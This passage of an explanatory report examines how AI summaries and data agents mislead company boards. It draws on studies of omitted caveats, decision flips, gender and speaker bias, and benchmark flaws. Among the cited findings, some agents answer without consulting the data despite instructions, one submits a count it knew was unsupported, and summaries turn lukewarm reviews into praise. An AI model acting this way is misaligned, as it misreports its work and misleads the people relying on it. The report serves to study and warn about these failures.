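3. That saved roughly 30 hours of production a month.
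4. Fitting took half a day per press.
5. Operators prefer the new curtain because it is easier to reset.
6. It costs 20% less than the old one.
7. The supplier can equip all forty factories by December.
8. In weekly tests it always stopped the ten slower presses in time, but it stopped the two fastest too late in 3 of 26 tests.
9. Two units arrived damaged, and the supplier replaced them.
10. Training took an hour per shift.

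An AI tool reduces this to three lines:

- In a 13-week trial on twelve presses, the new light curtain cut false stops by 70%.
- It costs 20% less than the old one, and operators prefer it.
- The supplier can equip all forty factories by December.

The report supports every word of the summary, but a director who reads only the summary will place the order without knowing that the guard is late on fast presses. A director who reads line 8 will hold off, at least until somebody explains why.

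The summary would get full marks for faithfulness. Measuring how much of the report it covers wouldn't reveal the problem either. The summary draws on five of the ten lines, and it would still draw on five if it mentioned the late stops instead of the operators' preference, but it would then support the opposite decision. Leaving out line 8 would do no harm if the other factories had only slow presses.

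### Why omissions are harder to count

Researchers have studied omissions far less than fabrications. For the February 2026 blog post *Dont ignore omissions!*, Reiter searched the papers from two 2025 conferences on language technology. At one, 96 papers mentioned "hallucination" and none mentioned "omission". At the other, 64 mentioned "hallucination" and one mentioned "omission". The search would have missed papers that call the problem "coverage" or "completeness", so the real imbalance is probably smaller. But in Reiter's archive of papers up to early 2024, the ratio was only about five to one, which suggests that interest in omissions has declined.

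Reiter thinks omissions are neglected partly because they are harder to detect. A translation should contain everything in the original, so a checker can look for gaps line by line. To check a summary, someone who knows the subject must first decide what its reader needed.

The number of omissions counted depends on whose list of important facts the checker uses. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) compares experts' answers to questions about cancer research papers with answers by GPT-5 and two Gemini models. Each model left out 64 to 68 points that the experts had included, and at most two of its statements were hallucinations or distortions. But each model also made 51 to 62 points that the papers supported and the experts had left out, so if the models' answers were the standard, the experts would have omitted nearly as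 much. Most of the models' omissions were minor, except on questions about methods. There, the models often failed to consider sample size or possible errors in the papers, which a decision-maker would particularly want to know about.

AI models agree little on what is important unless they are given guidance. When Fox and colleagues had two leading models grade the importance of the same medical details, the models' agreement was 0.18, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A different pair of models reached 0.66 with a written rubric.

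Fox and colleagues also tested whether AI checkers can detect omissions. They made pairs of clinical notes that differed by one error and used eight versions of a checker to score both notes. The checkers gave the flawed note the lower score 79% to 94% of the time when the error was an added or altered statement, but only 50% to 63% of the time when it was a missing fact. Guessing would have given 50%. Rewording the instructions and taking votes among several checks made little difference. Checking the note against a list of facts, as Fox and colleagues propose, worked better, but the two methods that did this still caught only 25% and 37% of the notes with omissions.

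Doctors may not have this weakness. In a separate study that Fox and colleagues cite, physicians caught omissions about as often as factual errors. A company that relies on an AI checker for its board summaries may therefore be automating the part of the review where people have the greatest advantage.

### Testing whether the decision survives

*When Summaries Distort Decisions*, a June 2026 paper on financial analysis, compares the decision a reader makes from the full text with the decision the same reader makes from the summary. If the decision changes, the summary has lost something that mattered, even if every sentence in it is true. This method doesn't require a list of the important facts in advance.

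The researchers used 300 management commentaries from quarterly filings and 297 transcripts of earnings calls, in which executives discuss results with analysts. All came from large US companies in the first three quarters of fiscal 2025. GPT-5.4-mini reduced each text to 20 bullet points, about 4% of its length. Two other models, acting as investors, read the original three times and the summary three times. Each time, they estimated the probability that the text pointed to a fall of more than 5% in the share price over the next quarter (bear), a rise of more than 5% (bull) or something in between (neutral). The researchers averaged the three readings and recorded a "flip" if the most likely outcome for the summary differed from the one for the original.

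Models don't always give the same answer twice, so the researchers also measured how often a decision changed when a model reread the original.

| What the model read | Flips, filings | Flips, earnings calls |
|---|---|---|
| The original again | 7.0% | 5.7% |
| A simple 20-point summary | 31.5% | 24.9% |
| A summary written to keep caveats and comparisons | 21.2% | 22.1% |
| Two models' summaries merged into one | 25.6% | 21.7% |
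| The better of two summaries, after an audit | 19.5% | 19.9% |

Simple summaries changed the decision for about 94 of the 300 filings, compared with 21 for rereading. To capture smaller shifts, the researchers took half the sum of the absolute changes in the three probabilities,

½ Σ |p<sub>summary</sub> − p<sub>original</sub>|.

For filings, this averaged 0.15 after a simple summary and 0.05 after rereading.

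To see which facts the summaries left out, the researchers then divided the filings into individual facts and had a model label each one as a headline (such as a rise in sales), as context that changes how to read a headline (such as a one-off cause) or as boilerplate. Context made up 25% of the facts in the original filings but only 9% in the summaries. Summaries of earnings calls kept more context because the calls were shorter, so the same 20 points covered more of each call.

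To test whether the missing context had caused the flips, the researchers added it back to the summaries that had changed a decision. This restored the original decision for 37% of the filings. Adding the same number of boilerplate or randomly chosen facts restored it for 16% to 19%. The context itself therefore made a difference, but it can't be the whole explanation because most of the flips remained.

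FutureSearch describes a similar pattern in one practitioner's account of using AI to summarise earnings releases. The summaries favoured vision statements, product launches and quotations from chief executives, and left out duller details that were more useful for forecasting.

The paper's remedy is to have two models summarise the same text and have an AI agent check the points where they differ. The agent searches the original for the relevant passages, judges whether each summary overstates them, and picks one summary without editing it. In early trials, letting the agent edit the summary made the results worse.

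In one case, executives at the defence company Lockheed Martin described Golden Dome, a US missile-defence project, as an opportunity they could not yet quantify. They also warned that they could not guarantee an end to problems on older programmes. One summary called munitions and Golden Dome "the main new upside" and left out the warning. The other kept both qualifications, and the agent chose it. The full transcript and the chosen summary each led to a neutral decision, while the rejected summary led to a bullish one.

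The audit's advantage over asking for caveats and comparisons was too small to rule out chance. Most of the improvement for filings therefore came from better instructions, which are much easier to adopt. With the audit, about one decision in five still changed.

A summary that changes a decision doesn't always make it worse, because the decision based on the full text may have been wrong. The researchers also tried the summaries in a commercial forecasting product and compared its predictions with actual returns. Compared with the full documents, audited summaries raised the correlation between predictions and returns by 8.3%, and simple summaries lowered it by roughly 13%. The paper gives only relative changes, and an 8% increase in a correlation close to zero can have little financial value. Still, the result suggests a good summary can be more useful than the original, at least to a model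 that might miss the important points in a long filing.

### Different models leave out different things

The same researchers compared simple summaries by four models. Summaries from any two models led to the same decision about 75% of the time. Some of the disagreement arises because decisions can vary when the same text is reread, but the models also differed in whether their summaries made companies look better or worse. The choice of model, which a purchasing department may have made on price, can therefore affect whether an investment committee buys a share.

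Giving a model the full text doesn't remove the problem. In *Same Text, Different Numbers*, Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026) had seven models score executives' answers in 1,946 earnings calls on 13 measures, such as sentiment and political risk. The correlation between the models' rankings of the calls averaged only 0.52, and ranged from 0.85 for sentiment to 0.23 for a simple count of specific details. Human analysts did not later disagree more about the calls on which the models had disagreed, so the disagreement probably came more from the models than from ambiguity in the executives' answers. Newer models disagreed less, but still substantially. This disagreement is also a reason for caution about the flip rates, which come from two models' readings.

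In *LLMs and Systematic Measurement Error*, revised in July 2026, Grieser, Cookson, Fathollahi and Venugopal treat omission as measurement error and distinguish it from injection, in which the model adds its own material. According to LeCompte's *Distortion/Bias in LLM Summaries of Text*, they had four models summarise large US companies' annual risk disclosures and earnings calls from 2005 to 2024, and examined how omission and injection affected the results.

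Systematic omissions can create a trend that doesn't exist, whereas random ones tend to cancel out in a large sample. In an invented example, a regulator uses AI summaries to track what share of companies report a serious cyber risk, and the true share is 60% every year. If the model misses 10% of these reports at first but 30% five years later, because filings have grown longer, the regulator will see the share fall from 54% to 42%. Adding more companies to the sample would only make the regulator more confident in the false trend.

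### Whose information goes missing

Omissions can also affect some people more than others. Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, copied social workers' descriptions of 617 older people in London and changed only the gender, so that Mrs Smith, for example, became Mr Smith. Four models summarised both versions, so any consistent difference between the summaries had to come from how the model treated gender.

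In its summaries, Google's Gemma used about 5% more physical-health terms and 8% more mental-health terms for men than for women. It used the word "complex" 167 times for men and 105 times for women, often about their medical history. One man had gone into hospital after a fall and received treatment for delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19. In its summary of an otherwise identical record about a woman, Gemma replaced these conditions with "subsequent health complications". Meta's Llama 3 showed no significant differences.

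Gemma mostly left out women's conditions rather than inventing men's. Rickman searched for 54 medical terms and found only 18 invented ones in nearly 30,000 summaries by the four models. The average differences are small, but councils allocate care according to need, and one vague summary could affect how quickly someone gets help. Rickman did not test whether care managers would have decided differently. A manager reading Mrs Smith's summary would have no way to notice the bias without a matching summary about a man.

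Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025), in *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, studied which politicians AI leaves out when it summarises a debate. They used 50 European Parliament debates from 2005 and 2006, containing 1,242 speeches, because the Parliament later stopped publishing official translations. Ordinary automatic scores were unsuitable for this. On one such score, a summary of a toy debate that omitted one of the three speakers scored higher (0.71) than an accurate paraphrase (0.62). The researchers therefore had another model extract what each summary attributed to each speaker, and compared that with the original speech.

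The summaries tended to represent speakers in the middle of a debate poorly. For Claude Sonnet 4, the researchers' statistical model gives a similarity score of about 0.46 for the first speaker, 0.17 for one halfway through and 0.22 for the last. The effect was weakest for GPT-5, while two small models omitted many of the middle speakers entirely. Telling the models to give equal attention to all speakers made no significant difference. Summarising each speech separately, grouping the results by theme and then combining them helped. With Claude Sonnet 4, this raised the middle speaker's score to about 0.26 but lowered the first speaker's to 0.38.

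Members who spoke languages other than English also tended to be represented less well, even when the models worked from the official English translations. The Claude models' summaries included more of what left-of-centre parties had said. The gap was mainly in how much of a speech the summaries kept, and less in whether they misrepresented it. The researchers adjusted for when a member spoke but not for how long, so differences in how the parties used their time could explain some of the gap.

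People who know what AI models tend to miss can exploit it. Bloomberg Government's *Investors, Companies Capitalize on AI-Parsed Financial Filings* (2026) reports that some companies now draft their filings so that AI models are more likely to miss or play down unwelcome information. Bradford Levy, a professor at the University of Chicago, has his students try this as a class exercise. They can't rewrite a filing but can reorder its sections, and some models are more likely to overlook sections in the middle. Managers could do the same with a board pack. They have always been able to put bad news in an appendix, but now they can first run the pack through the directors' AI tool to check that the tool misses it.

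### Real readers and longer documents

Few of these studies involve real decision-makers. In the financial experiments, models both wrote the summaries and made the decisions, under instructions to use only the text. An analyst who follows Lockheed Martin would know about its troubled older programmes and might wonder why a summary didn't mention them. A director with less knowledge of the business, or less time, might behave more like the models.

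The documents were also much shorter than a board pack. Rickman's records had at most 500 words, and the company filings averaged roughly 6,000. A 500-page board pack might have 200,000 words, so a two-page summary would be about 0.5% of its length, compared with 4% in the financial experiments. Longer summaries may not solve the problem. When the researchers lengthened some summaries from 20 points to 40, the probabilities moved closer to those for the originals, but the flip rate stayed well above the rate for rereading.

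Newer and larger models might do better, as GPT-5 did with the parliamentary debates. Few researchers have tested the strongest 2026 models on documents of several hundred pages, where directors have the most reason to use them.

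## Errors in AI-produced figures and dashboards

AI can now produce the figures in board packs as well as the text. A director can type "Are we gaining or losing active customers?" and get a number, a chart and a sentence of explanation within minutes. Such a tool, which developers call a data agent, is a language model with access to the company's databases. *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?* (Ma, Shankar and colleagues, 2026) reports that Uber's data agent handles more than 1.2 million queries a month. In September, OpenAI began selling one that builds dashboards (Kerner, 2026, *OpenAI's new data agent skips a benchmark*).

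### From a question to a chart

OpenAI first built a data agent for its own staff, who have 70,000 datasets to choose from. Xu, Suresh and Tang (2026), in *Inside OpenAI's in-house data agent*, describe how it works. For the director's question, a tool of this kind goes through roughly these steps:

1. It interprets the question. The director gave no dates and didn't define "active", so the tool has to ask or choose. OpenAI's agent asks, and if nobody replies it may default to the last seven or 30 days.
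2. It chooses tables. Many look alike. At OpenAI, some include people who use ChatGPT without logging in and some don't.
3. It writes a query, usually in SQL, the standard language for databases.
4. The database runs the query and returns the figures.
5. The tool draws a chart, which means choosing the scale and whether to plot totals or averages.
6. It adds a sentence about what the chart shows, and often why.

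A database rejects a query with a misspelt column name, but it returns a number as usual when a query counts the wrong customers. Xu and colleagues list faulty joins, misapplied filters and unhandled blanks among the mistakes that can "silently invalidate results". Their agent investigates when a result looks wrong, such as an empty table, so it can miss a number that is wrong but plausible.

Emma Tang, one of the agent's developers, told VentureBeat that the model often settles on a data table too confidently and starts the analysis. Her team got better results by making it compare more tables first.

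### Two definitions of "active customer"

Suppose the factory with press 4 sells its parts to seven customers, who placed these numbers of orders in the first three quarters of the year:

| Customer | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| C | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| D | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| E | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| F | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| G | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Active, if one order is enough | 5 | 6 | 7 |
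| Active, if it takes three orders | 4 | 3 | 2 |

The sales team counts anyone who ordered during the quarter, because every buyer is worth a phone call. The production planners count only customers with at least three orders, because those keep the presses busy. By the first definition, active customers rose by 40%. By the second, they fell by half. Both figures are correct, but a board deciding on a weekend shift would probably approve it after seeing the first chart and refuse it after seeing the second. (Total orders fell from 19 to 13.)

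Two definitions of "active" can differ by a single SQL clause, such as `HAVING COUNT(*) >= 3`. If the company hasn't written down what it means by "active", the AI tool has to pick a definition, and the chart looks equally finished whichever one it uses.

Other mistakes would change the same chart without producing an error message. To add delivery dates, the query might join the orders to a table of deliveries, which creates one row for every delivery. If customer C's only order in the third quarter went out in three deliveries, the query would count it as three orders. C would still qualify as active under the planners' definition, so their count of active customers would stay at three instead of falling to two.

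A filter can make a count just as misleading. Suppose the query keeps only orders with a sales region, and nobody has yet assigned regions to the new customers, F and G. The sales team's count is then five in every quarter and shows none of the growth.

The data can also be out of date or incomplete. If September's orders haven't reached the database, third-quarter sales will look lower than they were. At OpenAI, an employee asked why usage of one feature had dipped in December, and an AI agent traced the dip to a logging fault that had begun on 13 November. The agent found the fault because it had access to the company's internal documents as well as its tables. A tool with access only to the tables might have shown the dip as a real fall in usage.

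The sentence under a chart can suggest a cause that the data don't support. A board that reads "Active customers rose 40% after the spring price cut" may be inclined to cut prices again, but the table contains no data on prices or on what customers would have done without the cut. Ma and colleagues left questions such as "why are my sales going down?" out of their benchmark because such questions have no single stable answer. A high score on the benchmark is therefore little evidence that a tool can explain why a trend occurred, which is often what a board wants to know.

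### What the benchmarks count as correct

Two widely used benchmarks test whether a system can turn a question into a database query. BIRD's *A Big Bench for Large-Scale Database Grounded Text-to-SQLs* has more than 12,000 questions about 95 databases. The Snowflake version of XLANG Lab's *Spider 2.0* has 547 harder ones. The usual measure is execution accuracy, which *EntSQL* (2026), a newer benchmark, defines as the share of queries that return the same results as a reference query, regardless of order.

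*Argo-Bench* (Tomitsuka, Raayatsanati and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best system scored 82.4% on BIRD on 24 September 2026, compared with 93.0% for data engineers and database students. The best score on Spider 2.0-Snow was 96.7%, up from 23.8% when that benchmark was released.

These scores are reliable only if the reference queries are correct. Jin, Zhu and two colleagues audited the queries in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026). They found errors, which they defined to include ambiguous questions, in 52.8% of the examples in a BIRD subset and 62.8% of the 121 public examples from Spider 2.0-Snow. One BIRD question was about pupils in grades 1 to 12, but its reference query also counted kindergarten. After they corrected 100 BIRD examples, one system's score rose from 62% to 81%, moving it from seventh to first of the 16 they tested.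 XLANG Lab updated its reference queries after the audit, so the 62.8% error rate doesn't apply to the queries used for the 96.7% score.

A query can also pass a test for the wrong reason. On the simplest questions in *ESQ-Bench* (2026), 69 of the 75 queries that returned the right result used a different method from the reference query. Many of those methods may be sound, but a query that happens to give the right total this quarter could give the wrong one next quarter. Strict scoring can also reject reasonable answers. Hassanzadeh, Perlitz and colleagues point out in *Text-to-SQL Evaluation Toolkit* (2026) that a request for "a list of customers" might reasonably return names, ID numbers or both, but most tests accept only one answer.

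The bigger problem for a board is that these benchmarks supply much of the information a company may lack. BIRD gives systems hints about what terms mean, and Spider 2.0-Snow comes with prepared documentation. In the factory example, the hint would be the definition of "active", which would make the query easy. *GROUND* (2026) notes that BIRD and the original Spider don't make a company's approved metrics or required filters a main part of the test.

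### Data agents on larger tasks

Scores are lower when an agent has to find and combine the data itself. In Ma and colleagues' benchmark of 104 questions, each spanning at least two databases, the best agent answered 57% correctly. The grading was lenient, as an answer passed if it contained the right result, even alongside wrong information.

In *Same Context, Different Agents*, Sourati, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on 1,514 tasks from five benchmarks. The two strongest, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 82% and 81% on questions about collections of messy files, and between 59% and 72% on the other benchmarks. Once an agent had looked at the data, its wrong answers came most often from selecting the wrong part of it and rarely from arithmetic mistakes.

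Some agents answered without looking at the data. GPT-5.5, an older model, used no tools before answering on 54% of tasks, despite an instruction to compute its answers from the data. Across all seven models, answers given without looking at the data were right 7% of the time, compared with 44% for answers given after looking. A director who sees only the finished chart can't tell whether the agent looked at the data.

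One possible remedy is to describe the data for the agent in advance, including what each table contains and how the tables fit together. This helped the weaker models, but it left the average accuracy of the three strongest roughly unchanged and sometimes led them to stop checking the data. In those runs, their accuracy fell from 68% to 31%. An AI verifier was also a weak safeguard, since it approved 87% of these models' wrong answers.

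Tomitsuka and colleagues' test most closely resembles a large company's systems. They simulated a New York food-delivery business with 81 million orders and put its records in a warehouse of 235 tables. Fourteen models then attempted 210 tasks, such as forecasting, finding fraud and building dashboards. The researchers knew the true answers because they had created the business. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, but it fully solved only 34.8% of the tasks, scoring at least 95 out of 100 on each.

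It did better on dashboards, averaging 84.6. But across all models, 66.9% of the dashboard tables with the right structure scored zero for their values. A dashboard built on one of these tables would load normally but show wrong numbers.

One dashboard task, to determine whether discounts had paid off for members and non-members, depended on the definition of "member", a term much like "active customer". A member whose card was declined kept the benefits for seven days and then lost them, but the contract stayed in the records for weeks. Twenty-four failing runs counted everyone with a contract as a member, and seven of these got every other figure right to within a few dollars. The three successful runs used the billing history and checked the result against orders that had received a member benefit.

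In another task, the data warehouse held hourly location reports from couriers' phones, although the app sent them every half hour. GPT-6 Astra noticed the gap and wrote that its count didn't establish how many reports the app had sent, but it submitted the count anyway. A dashboard would probably show the number without this caveat.

Tomitsuka and colleagues work for TextQL, which develops data agents, and they caution that their scores don't estimate performance at a real company. The consultants who helped design the simulated data warehouse said it differed most from their customers' systems in having no outdated tables that contradicted the current ones.

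### Accuracy on real company data

Good public evidence from real companies is scarce, partly because they can't release their records. In a talk published by InfoQ (2026), an engineer described a data agent that their company began building in 2024, when leading systems scored 85% to 91% on the original Spider benchmark. The company tested the first version on about fifty of its own questions, and it got fewer than 40% right. Some of its queries ran without errors but led to wrong conclusions, because the system had no access to the company's business rules and metric definitions. The 40% figure is now out of date, because models have improved a great deal and the company has rebuilt the system several times. Missing definitions are still a problem wherever nobody has written them down.

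*Schema-Free Text-to-SQL* (2026) addresses the same gap with a method that learns a database's structure from employees' past queries. In an industrial deployment with 240 tables, experts preferred its results 70% of the time, which is encouraging, although a query they preferred could still be wrong.

*The blueprint for trusted AI analytics* (2026), by the vendor WisdomAI, reports that Claude got more than a quarter of 30 questions about a live company database wrong, while WisdomAI's own product scored 20 points higher on the test, which WisdomAI chose. Kerner reports that OpenAI launched its commercial data agent without a published benchmark in the same week that its rival Databricks released one. *Text to SQL* (Dave, 2026), a database consultant's blog post, describes three companies that gave such tools to business staff and quietly stopped using them within months. Three anecdotes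 are weak evidence, but they suggest that a tool can work in a demonstration and still fall out of use.

A company can test its own agent much as OpenAI does. Staff write a correct query for each important figure, and the company regularly compares the agent's answers with the results of those queries.

### What a reader can check

A writer can express doubt in words, as in the maintenance log's "think it's the relay". A bar showing seven active customers doesn't indicate any doubt unless someone adds a note or an error range, and it looks just as solid when the query is wrong. Even an error range may mislead. In Argo-Bench, the ranges that models gave as 80% likely to contain the true figure contained it only 44.8% of the time.

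In *Vibe Visualizing*, Lee, Ward and colleagues (2026) watched 20 people with no training in charts use ChatGPT to analyse data on films or cars. Two participants got nearly identical line charts of film budgets and takings that showed opposite trends, because one plotted yearly averages and the other yearly totals. ChatGPT often made such choices without disclosing them. Several participants trusted the charts because they looked clear, and the researchers found only three attempts to verify the data in 60 sessions. They didn't test whether the same people would have questioned a written answer more, so the study doesn't show that people question charts less than prose.

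Showing the SQL query lets an analyst check it, but most directors can't read SQL. Being able to read it may not be enough to catch errors. *Natural Language Interfaces for Databases* (2025) studied people who knew SQL and found that their positive remarks about a query did not reliably distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

A plain-language account of the method is easier to read, but readers still miss many errors. Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, gave ten marketing and sales professionals AI analyses of a hypothetical television maker's sales. They repeatedly warned participants about mistakes and offered a bonus to those who did best at finding them. One analysis was supposed to find the best price between $800 and $1,200 but had tried only $1,000. Five of the ten noticed. In a second survey, eight of nine noticed when the explanation set out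 each step separately, but only four of nine did when it also listed alternative methods. Participants were worse at spotting omissions, and most didn't notice that one explanation of sales peaks ignored holidays.

The two surveys included only 28 of these professionals, who are the closest this research comes to executives. There is very little evidence on executives who use AI-built dashboards for real decisions, and usage counts such as Uber's and GenAI.mil's don't help here.

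Showing a director the metric's definition probably helps more than showing the query. Anyone can read "customers with at least one order this quarter" and object that one order isn't much. But the definition won't show that the query counted one order three times or dropped two customers without a region. A list of the customers included in the number might expose such errors. At the factory, the sales director would see at once that F and G were missing, and a company with thousands of customers could check a random sample of twenty against its order files.

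## Experiments on people who read AI summaries

The experiments on financial summaries used AI models as investors. Researchers have tested human readers less often, and most of those readers were members of the public with little at stake. A few experiments involved executives, civil servants or trained researchers.

### Lukewarm reviews that became praise

The best-known experiment, reported by Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025) in *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, is about shopping. Before testing any readers, the researchers measured how often AI summaries change the tone of a text. They had GPT-4o-mini label each original and each summary as positive, neutral or negative, and counted a change whenever the labels differed. Across all the models they tried, on product reviews and news interviews, the tone changed in 26.4% of cases. They also found that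 10.1% of summaries resembled the opening third of the text noticeably more than the middle third.

The labelling may inflate the first figure. GPT-4o-mini agreed with the customers' own star ratings on 92% of 500 Amazon reviews. If it mislabelled 8% of originals and, independently, 8% of summaries, it could report a change of tone in up to

1 − 0.92² ≈ 15%

of cases even if the tone never changed. In an earlier version of the paper, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (2025), the rate for Llama 3 8B's summaries of product reviews was 14.5%. GPT-4o-mini probably makes the same mistake on a review and its summary fairly often, which would produce no false alarm, so some of the 14.5% is likely to be real.

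In an experiment described in UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, 70 people read either original reviews of products such as headsets, headlamps and radios, or AI summaries of those reviews. The researchers picked summaries that had turned a neutral or negative review into a positive one. Participants said they would buy the product in 84% of cases after reading a summary and 52% after reading an original review. The paper's abstract describes this as "32% more likely", but the difference is 32 percentage points, which means readers of the summaries were about 60% more likely to buy. They were also willing to pay 4.5% more.

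Summaries like these are rare. In the earlier version of the paper, each model turned a neutral or negative product review positive in only about 4% of its summaries, and shifts from positive to neutral were more common. If 4% of summaries each raise the chance of a purchase by 32 percentage points, the average effect is about one extra purchase per hundred readers, and shifts in the other direction could cancel that out. However, a small average effect does little to reassure a company that has one important decision to make.

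The experiment also doesn't show why people bought more. Nobody read an AI summary that kept the original tone, so some of the effect could come from a summary being shorter and tidier than a customer review. A reviewer of the paper complained that it didn't compare AI with human summarisers, and Alessa and colleagues agreed that they couldn't say whether AI was better or worse. Alessa suggested that the effect could be stronger when the stakes are high. It could also be weaker, because someone spending a company's money has more reason to read the original.

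The researchers tried 18 remedies, including better instructions, and none worked for every model and text. For Llama 3 8B's summaries of product reviews, the most effective remedy was making negative words less likely. This cut the share of summaries that changed the review's tone from 14.5% to 13.6%, but raised the share that favoured the review's opening from 7.0% to 18.4%.

### Reading the summary before the source

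Directors often read the summary of a board paper before the paper itself. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested whether the order matters, again with Amazon products. They recruited 278 US adults online and asked them to imagine buying a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and garbage bags for a friend. Participants read each product's description and rated, on five-point scales, how they felt about the product and how likely they were to buy it. Half then read an AI summary of customer reviews, rated the product again, read four actual reviews and rated it a third time. The other half read the reviews before the summary.

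The researchers edited Amazon's own AI summaries by hand to make a positive and a negative version of each. For example, a camera's autofocus was fast in the positive summary and slow in the negative one. Participants saw every combination of positive and negative summaries and reviews, so the two sometimes conflicted.

On average, an AI summary moved people's feelings about a product by 0.64 points in the direction of its verdict. The average hides large differences, which the researchers' statistical model makes it possible to estimate:

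| AI summary | Shift if read before the reviews | Shift if read after the reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 0.3 points | 0.2 points |
| Negative | 1.5 points | 0.6 points |

People who already liked a product from its description had little room to like it more, which may partly explain why negative summaries had a larger effect.

The customer reviews had about the same influence whether people read them first or second. When the reviews contradicted the AI summary, people moved further towards the reviews. Participants left their rating of the product unchanged 46% of the time after reading a summary that conflicted with the reviews, but only 23% of the time after reading reviews that conflicted with the summary.

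This is good news for anyone who reads the source after the summary. But Wang and colleagues required every participant to read the source, which was just four reviews that take a minute or two to read. A director would need 17 hours to read a 500-page pack and correct a first impression, and nobody would be requiring them to do it.

Participants also seemed to underestimate how much the AI summaries influenced them. In about 28% of cases, they ranked the reviews as more helpful even though the summary had moved their rating further. The opposite happened in about 5% of cases. Some of the 28% may not be mistakes, because reviews give reasons, and a person can reasonably find them more helpful even when swayed by the summary. Still, if a survey asks directors how much AI influences them, their answers may be too low.

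People can also use summaries to find the right source. *AI Overviews in Academic Search* (2026) tested AI summaries of search results on people looking for research papers. The main results all slightly favoured the summaries, but the differences could have been due to chance. The participants wanted the papers themselves, so they had a reason to keep reading, unlike a director who only wants the gist.

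### Wrong summaries and the memory of a video

Sim, Eiger and Kohno (2026), in *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation*, found that having seen an event may offer less protection than one would hope against errors in an AI-written account of it. This could apply to directors who read AI-written minutes of a meeting they attended, though they should be better able to catch an error than someone who wasn't there.

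SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants watched a 25-second animation of a red car reaching a junction and hitting a pedestrian. Some saw a version with a stop sign, and others saw one with a yield sign. A day or two later, they read a summary of the video and answered 12 two-choice questions. For some participants, the summary named the wrong sign.

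Among participants who had read an accurate summary, 83.6% remembered the right sign, compared with 44.8% of those who had read a misleading one, which is slightly worse than guessing. The gap means that the summary determined the answer for at least 39 in every 100 participants. Nearly all participants still remembered some of the video, since 96.6% could say whether the scene took place by day or at night. With 328 participants left after the researchers removed those who failed attention checks, a gap this large between the two groups would almost never arise by chance.

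Telling people that AI had written the summary did not help, according to the Taiwanese news site Yam News. Their familiarity with AI and their trust in it made no difference either.

This also happens without AI. In 1978 the psychologist Elizabeth Loftus and her colleagues ran much the same experiment with slides of an accident and a written suggestion of the wrong road sign. They found that misinformation distorted memory more when people received it just before the memory test than just after the event. Sim and colleagues also gave people the summary shortly before the test. Directors who first read the draft minutes of one meeting on the way into the next are in a similar position, and the draft may alter the memory they need to correct it.

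A director would probably remember an argument about a loan better than a stranger remembers a road sign in a cartoon. The researchers had also planted the error about the sign by editing AI-written summaries. To see what errors AI makes on its own, they asked ChatGPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite for 20 summaries of the two videos. Nineteen did not mention that the car hit the pedestrian, but two short clips and one prompt are too few to give a general error rate.

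An earlier experiment found a smaller effect from misleading summaries. In *Slip Through the Chat*, Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2025) divided 180 people who had read an article into five groups. One group did nothing further, and the other four read an honest summary, read a misleading summary, discussed the article with an honest chatbot, or discussed it with a misleading one. According to PsyPost's *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation*, the misleading chatbot produced the most false memories. The misleading summary produced slightly more than the honest versions, but the difference could have been chance. With roughly 36 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. The results suggest that if an AI tool is wrong about a board paper, a director who questions the tool could be misled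 more than one who only reads its summary.

### Guessing who wrote it

Readers who could recognise AI writing might at least know when to be careful. In *LLM or Human?*, Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026) tested whether 69 people with training in machine learning or a related subject could recognise it. More than 80% of them had a doctorate or were working towards one. They read summaries of machine-learning papers in three versions, one written by the papers' authors, one that Llama 3.1 8B wrote from the full paper, and one in which the same model rewrote the authors' text.

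For half of the participants, the researchers identified who had written each summary. They asked the other 33 to guess. This second group guessed correctly 35 times out of 98, or 36%, compared with the 33% expected from picking at random. They did worst on the summaries that AI had written from scratch. Of these 33 summaries, they attributed 20 to a human, 10 to a human with AI editing and only 3 to AI alone. They were moderately confident in their answers.

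These participants knew the subject and how language models work, and the model was small and two years old. Most directors have less training, and they read text by much better models. They are unlikely to do better than chance at telling whether AI wrote a short, conventional text, though a company's chairman may well notice that a paper doesn't sound like the finance director who supposedly wrote it.

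Chief Justice Bell's suggestion that management disclose its use of AI in board reports would spare directors from guessing, but it may not make them more careful. In Akpinar and colleagues' experiment, average trust in the human-written summaries was 0.38 among people who had to guess the author and 0.78 among people who knew, on a scale from −2 to 2. For the rewritten summaries, it was 0.28 and 0.83. Trust in the fully AI-written ones was almost the same in both groups, at 0.51 and 0.54. Disclosure seems to have increased trust in texts a human had worked on without reducing trust in the fully AI-written ones. The groups were small, and the summaries contained no planted errors for a warier reader to find.

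### Executives, civil servants and experience with AI

*Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions* (Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders, 2025), a Harvard Business Review article, describes the experiment whose participants most resemble a board. About 300 managers and executives looked at the recent price of Nvidia's shares and privately forecast the price a month later. Half then discussed the question in small groups, and the other half consulted ChatGPT instead. Everyone then made a second forecast.

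The executives who used ChatGPT raised their forecasts by about $5 on average, while those who talked to their peers lowered theirs by about $2. The ChatGPT users' second forecasts were less accurate than those of the discussion groups.

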